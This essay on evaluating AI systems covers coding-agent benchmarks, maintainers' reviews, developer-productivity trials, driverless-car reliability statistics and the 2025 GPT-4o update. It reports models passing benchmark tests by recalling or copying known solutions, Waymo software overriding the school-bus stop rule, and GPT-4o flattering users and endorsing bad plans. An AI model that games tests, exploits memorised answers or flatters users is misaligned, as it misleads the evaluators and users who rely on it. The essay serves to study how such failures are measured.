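In one attempt that passed the tests, the agent wrote a function for cutting out part of a text without splitting an emoji. It included unnecessary checks, didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average for the four attempts that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken. The agent had therefore done much of the work, even though its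 score on these four would be 100% by the tests and 0% by METR's review.

The sample is too small to show how often this happens. If half of all test-passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would still include no fit ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR's own staff rather than maintainers. Both projects have unusually high standards, whereas a company that wants a quick internal tool may not mind missing documentation.

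### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI, although some may have guessed from the style.

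METR also slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best score anyone could expect from this review, and adjusted the AI results to match:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on the tests, or 24 points lower after this adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Among changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about four in ten written by AI and nearly seven in ten written by people.

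Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the issue despite passing the tests. Maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's changes passed the tests and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and it rests on only 47 human changes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure is about 54% to 80%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its error estimates. Across that range, the adjusted gap runs from about 15 to 29 points, so it is less precise than it looks but very unlikely to be zero.

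The two acceptance rates are not a fair comparison of AI and people, because the human changes had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and none of the five models is current. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and every attempt that passed in the 2025 study would have needed tests added.

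### How often graders' agreement is disclosed

The 68% figure suggests that maintainers disagree a good deal, but it doesn't show how much two maintainers of the same project would agree today. Only one project had two maintainers in the study, and METR gave each of that project's changes to just one of them, so nobody could calculate a kappa. The disagreements seem to be mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% ready on average.

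Many studies that rely on human graders disclose less than this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the analysis Tallam cited in the Hindustan Times, examined 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. All of them used people to judge long pieces of machine-written text, such as summaries and stories. Only 46% reported how much the graders agreed. The papers typically used three graders and about 170 pieces of text, and none had calculated in advance how many pieces it needed.

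The analysis left out code, so the 46% figure doesn't cover studies of coding agents. That figure may be an improvement on earlier practice, since *LongEval* (2023) found that only 12 of 44 papers on summarising long documents reported agreement, but the two reviews covered different kinds of paper.

Mei and colleagues also point out that low agreement can come from unclear instructions or from real differences in taste. A maintainer who rejects a change because it's hard to read may be applying a project rule or her own preference. To tell these apart, researchers need several people to review the same change and record their reasons.

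### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail good work. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were the cause. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

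In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests require a detail that the issue never mentions. For example, the tests for one problem require a function named "get_annotation". An agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails, because the tests can't start. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One of these problems came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the agent was given a description of only one.

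The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, 82 of the 500 would be faulty. That is 16%, well above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. If those 82 problems were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

Some models passed the unfair tests, probably because the answers were in their training data. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about the option from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also prompted three models from different companies, and each could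 reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. Tests that require an unstated name therefore favour agents that have memorised the original fix over those that work out their own.

These faults also affect METR's comparison, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 issues, though OpenAI's audit suggests the true rate may be higher. But suppose 16% of METR's issues had unfair tests and every agent had fixed those issues correctly. If maintainers accepted four in ten of those fixes, their overall acceptance rate would rise by only about six points, so most of the 35-point gap would remain.

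OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

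The engineers formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's analysis, a sensible precaution given how strongly a model's suggestions had influenced the crowdworkers who labelled conversations about vaccines. The engineers were also more likely than the agents to choose tests that checked too little as the main fault, doing so in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests inflate scores by letting incomplete fixes pass.

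The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken 30% of tasks, whether because the tests were too easy or because it guessed or knew what they required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

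A buyer can't correct for these problems by adding or subtracting a few points, because strict tests lower the score, lenient tests and remembered answers raise it, and the net effect may differ between models. OpenAI's audit may also have missed some lenient tests, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes has no such records.

OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It also points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Experts write its tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. This kind of grading avoids rejecting a correct function because it has the wrong name, but it costs much more, and the result depends on how much the reviewers agree.

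### Predicted and measured time savings

Someone choosing a coding tool mostly wants to know whether it will save time, and neither tests nor maintainers' verdicts measure that. METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

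Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge may explain part of the slowdown, because a developer who gets nearly finished code still has to read, understand and fix it. METR took the 18 issues in its 2025 comparison from this same trial. The developers' mistaken belief resembles that of the GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial, who didn't seem to notice that the chatbot hadn't helped them.

The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools and shouldn't be applied to today's. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

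| | Working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

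The timings had become harder to interpret too. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR is now considering shorter and better-paid trials, tasks that it chooses itself, and trials in which each developer uses AI on all of their tasks or none. That last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

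METR's trouble finding a control group is a good reason to run a randomised trial before release, because people who already depend on a tool are often unwilling to give it up.

### When there is more code than people can read

Passing a maintainer's review is a useful standard only while maintainers have time to review properly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

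The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%.

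The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

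| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than with a new feature. Reverts should have jumped if AI had added a lot of broken code, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

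It's much weaker evidence that quality held up. A merge rate shows how many changes passed review, and here review had become easier to pass, because no person can refuse a change that nobody reads. A revert requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, which may take months and may be harder when fewer people know the code. Developers often repair a faulty change with further edits instead of undoing it, so it never counts as a revert. The share of reverts can also fall because the number of pull requests has risen. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't show up in any of these figures.

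In the same study, developers' bug fixes had grown 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. This could be a warning sign, because developers may have been repairing new bugs rather than clearing a backlog of old ones, but He and colleagues didn't have the records to tell which.

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. The share of other pull requests that got a human review stayed at about 80%. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For the most heavily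 automated contributors, it was under 30%.

A company that merges some changes without human review could ask maintainers whether they would have accepted a random sample of them. If it mixed in some changes that people had reviewed, as METR did with its 47 human-written ones, it could also estimate how much of the rejection rate was ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

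## Driverless cars: rare failures and the safety driver

Unlike a bad change to a company's code, a fatal crash cannot be undone. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a car can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Testers therefore need to know how strongly a long run without failures suggests that a car is safe, and how much weaker that evidence is if a person behind the wheel sometimes took over.

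### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of failing in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would give such a run less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they can't rule out is the one for which:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

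Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule works for anything testers can count. If reviewers read 300 of the benefits chatbot's answers and find no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. This assumes the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the 300 answers count as only 210, and the error rate could be as high as 3/210, or about 1.4%.

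The 99 clean cases in the Kenyan clinics' own check give a bound of about 3%, well below the 7.8% that the panel of physicians later found. The rule accounts for chance in which cases were checked, but not for lenient reviewers.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

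| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single one, to show the cars are no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the last row is much larger because testers have to tell two similar rates apart, which they can do only by counting failures. Over 11 billion miles, cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths.

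The 275-million-mile test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. A car would need to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver to have an 80% chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The human death rate changes too. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, a test of about 224 million miles would be enough, although the driverless cars would be no safer than before.

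### Repeated questions and untested roads

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system doesn't change.

Suppose the 300 chatbot answers came from 30 questions asked ten times each, and the chatbot always answers the same question the same way. The reviewers have then tested only 30 different cases, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. Test miles can also be repetitive, if a fleet spends a month driving the same few streets. All the cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a fault that affects one car at a certain kind of junction will probably affect the rest.

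To illustrate the second assumption, a car might drive 3 million miles on dry roads without a crash, which gives an upper bound of one crash per million miles. If a tenth of its driving after release is on snow, and it crashes there 50 times per million miles, its overall rate will be at least five per million. The bound was correct for dry roads but doesn't apply to driving that includes snow.

Reliability is harder to assess after the software changes, because testers usually have some reason to believe that the new version is at least as good as the old one, and they need a way to combine that belief with the evidence from the miles driven.

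### The argument from 1993

Two papers about aircraft and other critical systems reached much the same conclusion more than 20 years before Kalra and Paddock. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

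Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep going. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, who has watched it run for *t₀* hours without a failure:

chance of a further *t* hours without failure = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

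Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, and the rare ones remain. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold after the first measurement, but the average time between failures grew only 3.7-fold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

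Driving is a less demanding case than flying airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate for human driving works out to about one death in 3.7 million hours. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is about 270 times stricter. A large fleet of cars can therefore drive the necessary miles, but a company would normally have such a fleet only after release.

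### How to need fewer miles

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report posted on an engineers' mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from being fatal, so a car that crashes less should also cause fewer deaths. He read from RAND's graph that a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

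Crash rates are a good way to estimate the risk of death as long as a similar share of crashes are fatal for driverless cars and human drivers. A driverless car might avoid most scrapes in car parks but occasionally fail at high speed, and then its crash rate would make it look safer than it is. Expecting a million miles without any crash was unrealistic. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, though most were too minor for California's official reports. If the cars do crash, testers have to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, which takes more miles unless the difference is large.

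Another way is to use what engineers already know about the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with the developer's confidence, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. They then assume the worst case that fits this belief. If the car misses its target, it is only very slightly more dangerous than people, which is the hardest kind of failure to detect by driving. When nobody dies in testing, their result for 95% confidence reduces to:

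miles needed = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

Here *θ* is the developer's prior confidence, *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is the target rate, a hundredth of *p*. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles are enough to show that the car is no more deadly than people. With 10%, the car needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND calculated.

With 95% prior confidence, the formula gives zero test miles, because the developer has already assumed what the test was supposed to show. The developer therefore needs good grounds for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from simulated driving, the record of similar systems, or checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.

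Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about relying on a record of past success. They estimated that a method of building software that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has a (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again, so a developer would need eight earlier successes to justify 90% confidence. The developer would also have to know that all eight earlier cars had been 100 times as safe as people. By the rule of three, showing this for one car would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

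Simulation provides more miles, but their value depends on how realistic they are. By 2020, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. A simulated pedestrian who is more predictable than a real one creates the same problem as the simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot trial. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

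### Evidence after a software change

Developers can't wait for 275 million miles before fixing a bug. The fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence a developer can keep. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under their strong prior belief. The further driving needed for the new version depends on how sure the developer is that it is no worse:

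| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt about whether the new version is at least as good as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the developer had 90% confidence that the old version met a very ambitious target, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If the developer can justify the stronger belief for the new version too, it could reduce the driving needed by assessing that version from scratch.

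The same table applies when a car moves to a new city, but the confidence needed is that the new roads are no more dangerous. Changing a chatbot's instructions also raises the question of whether its 300 clean answers still count as evidence. Reviewing another 300 answers takes little work, so a chatbot company has much less excuse than a carmaker for relying on the old ones.

### What a safety driver hides

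Companies usually begin road tests with a safety driver at the wheel. Once she has braked, nobody can see what the car would have done, so the record understates the car's own crashes:

crashes on record = crashes the car would have had alone × (1 − share the driver prevents)

Suppose a car with a safety driver has one crash per million miles. The car alone would have had five if the driver prevents 80% of crashes, or 20 if she prevents 95%, and the company might not know which percentage is right. The same problem affects a record with no deaths. If the driver prevents 90% of deaths, 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car alone is less than ten times as deadly as human drivers.

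Safety drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, so a company that counts every takeover as a failure will include some that were not. A fall in takeovers may mean that the software is improving, or that drivers trust it more and step in too late. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning but unsuitable as the basis for a safety claim.

According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco had 15.7 crashes per million miles, almost the same as the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Without anyone at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 14.1, but Cruise's had 58.6 in a pilot and 63.9 in regular service. The rate with safety drivers would therefore have predicted Waymo's driverless rate well but greatly underestimated Cruise's. The Cruise figures come from only about 750,000 miles, and the crashes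 with and without safety drivers came from different reporting systems, so safety drivers may not explain the whole difference.

Waymo used simulation to estimate which crashes its safety drivers had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. When an operator had taken over, engineers recreated the scene in a simulator, let the software continue driving and predicted how other road users would have reacted. If the simulated car touched anything, they added the event to the crash record. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the paper, 29 were simulated, so counting only the real ones would have missed more than half.

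Waymo's car rear-ended another vehicle only once, in a simulated crash. The other vehicle had cut in front of it and immediately braked, apparently to provoke it.

Including these events is much better than ignoring them, but the result depends on how engineers assume other people would have reacted. If the simulated driver of the car behind brakes a moment sooner than a real one would, a collision goes uncounted. Engineers can test the simulator on real crashes in which nobody took over, but they can't check its predictions for the events that matter most here, because the operator took over before a crash could happen.

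Waymo's 6.1 million miles of driving were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two least severe categories of crash, which are far more common than fatal ones. Waymo did not claim that they were enough to draw firm conclusions about deaths.

### The crash in Tempe

The calculation above assumes that the safety driver is watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and was relying on the safety driver to react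 in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone.

The investigators put the immediate blame on the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Safety drivers are more likely to become complacent as the car improves. If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles, a driver at 25 miles per hour will wait an average of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between emergencies. She then has a second or two to notice the emergency and act. Radiologists have a similar problem with rare cancers, but they can look at a mammogram for as long as they like.

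A safety driver is therefore another part of the system that needs testing. A company could use cameras to check whether its drivers watch the road, and stage hazards on a closed track to measure how many they catch. Without such a measurement, the company can't reliably estimate what share of crashes its drivers prevent, or tell how much of a clean safety record is due to the car.

### 271 million miles without a driver

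Waymo's cars no longer need anyone at the wheel. Waymo counts about 271 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Several comparisons with human drivers now exist:

| Driverless miles | What was compared | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower |
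| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% lower |
| About 50 million | Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% lower |
| 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
| 271 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the studies by Kusano and others that produced the figures for 7.1 million miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million. The later study, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, divided crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, it found that injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections, by 92% for pedestrians, and by 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. These figures count all crashes, whoever was at fault.

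The 68% figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, and is the most independent result in the table. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving in four markets between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo has driven much less there than in the other three markets, so chance may partly explain the difference.

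Waymo's newest figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare well, because human drivers at the average 2013 rate would have only about three in 271 million miles. These miles also don't meet RAND's test, which was for a single unchanging system, because Waymo has updated its software many times.

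Most criticism of these figures concerns the human drivers used for comparison. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledged that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to make this comparison, and Waymo wanted a benchmark based on a competent, safe driver. The headline figures instead use an average of all drivers, including those who are drunk or texting. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. But even if 41% of serious-injury crashes were removed from the human record, Waymo's 95% reduction would fall only to about 92%.

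Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which could partly explain the lower claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that when the insurance comparison used only recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 90% for injury claims and 86% for property damage, barely smaller than before.

People often don't report small collisions to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better compared with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite a study that suggests 60% of human drivers' crashes go unreported, compared with 25% of injuries. Comparisons of minor crashes are therefore less reliable than those of serious ones.

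All of these results come from a limited range of roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the human benchmark on an earlier version of Waymo's safety page covers surface streets. The figures are good evidence about Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate, but weak evidence about driving on a rural motorway in snow or about another company's cars.

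*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage figures. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results fit the large drops in intersection crashes in Waymo's data.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

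Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation of the fault. Waymo had designed the software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop correctly for a bus, then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way, overriding the rule meant to protect children.

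The fault appeared in software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, around the start of the school year. Driving during the summer holidays would have included few stopped school buses, so even a very large number of test miles could have contained little relevant evidence. Waymo's crash statistics didn't reveal the problem either, because they don't count a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no injuries from the fault.

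Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and formally recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). He made the claim only a few weeks after the update, so Waymo had little driving on real school routes to support it.

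In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation. Estimating the violation rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need 3,000 recorded encounters without a violation, all with the same version of the software.

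## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: user ratings, testers' doubts and a withdrawn release

A chatbot that flatters people is harder to catch than a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus. A bystander can report the car, but the users best placed to report the flattery may enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users had liked the new version. The company began to withdraw the update three days after everyone had received it.

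The update's fault was *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often by flattering users or agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety concern, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

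### What went into the update

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. The rating combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

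A new signal can change which answer wins even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the rating and approval for the rest, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

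### Good scores and a vague doubt

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the new version, which staff call "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
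| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

This failure could have been foreseen. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process.

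OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

It's hard to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. OpenAI gave no figures for how many testers had objected, or how often they had objected to earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers feel that something is off about every new version, a company that always listened to them would never release anything. Still, even a vague doubt is a good reason to run another test, though it is a weak reason to cancel a release. Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers which conversations had bothered them,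 run the old and new versions on those conversations, and had other people compare the answers without knowing which was which.

### Why approval can't measure flattery

Thumbs-up ratings helped to train the new version and were also among the measures in the user trial. A good trial result was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether the training had the right goal. The crowdworkers' labels that GPT-4 had influenced were a poor test of GPT-4 for a similar reason.

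An average rating can also rise while the worst answers multiply. Suppose a trial covers 100,000 conversations with each version, and in 2,000 of them someone describes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's café, and asks for an opinion:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the 98,000 ordinary conversations | 70% | 72% |
| Approval in the 2,000 conversations about a bad plan | 50% | 80% |
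| **Overall approval** | **69.6%** | **72.2%** |
| Bad plans that the chatbot endorses | 200 | 800 |

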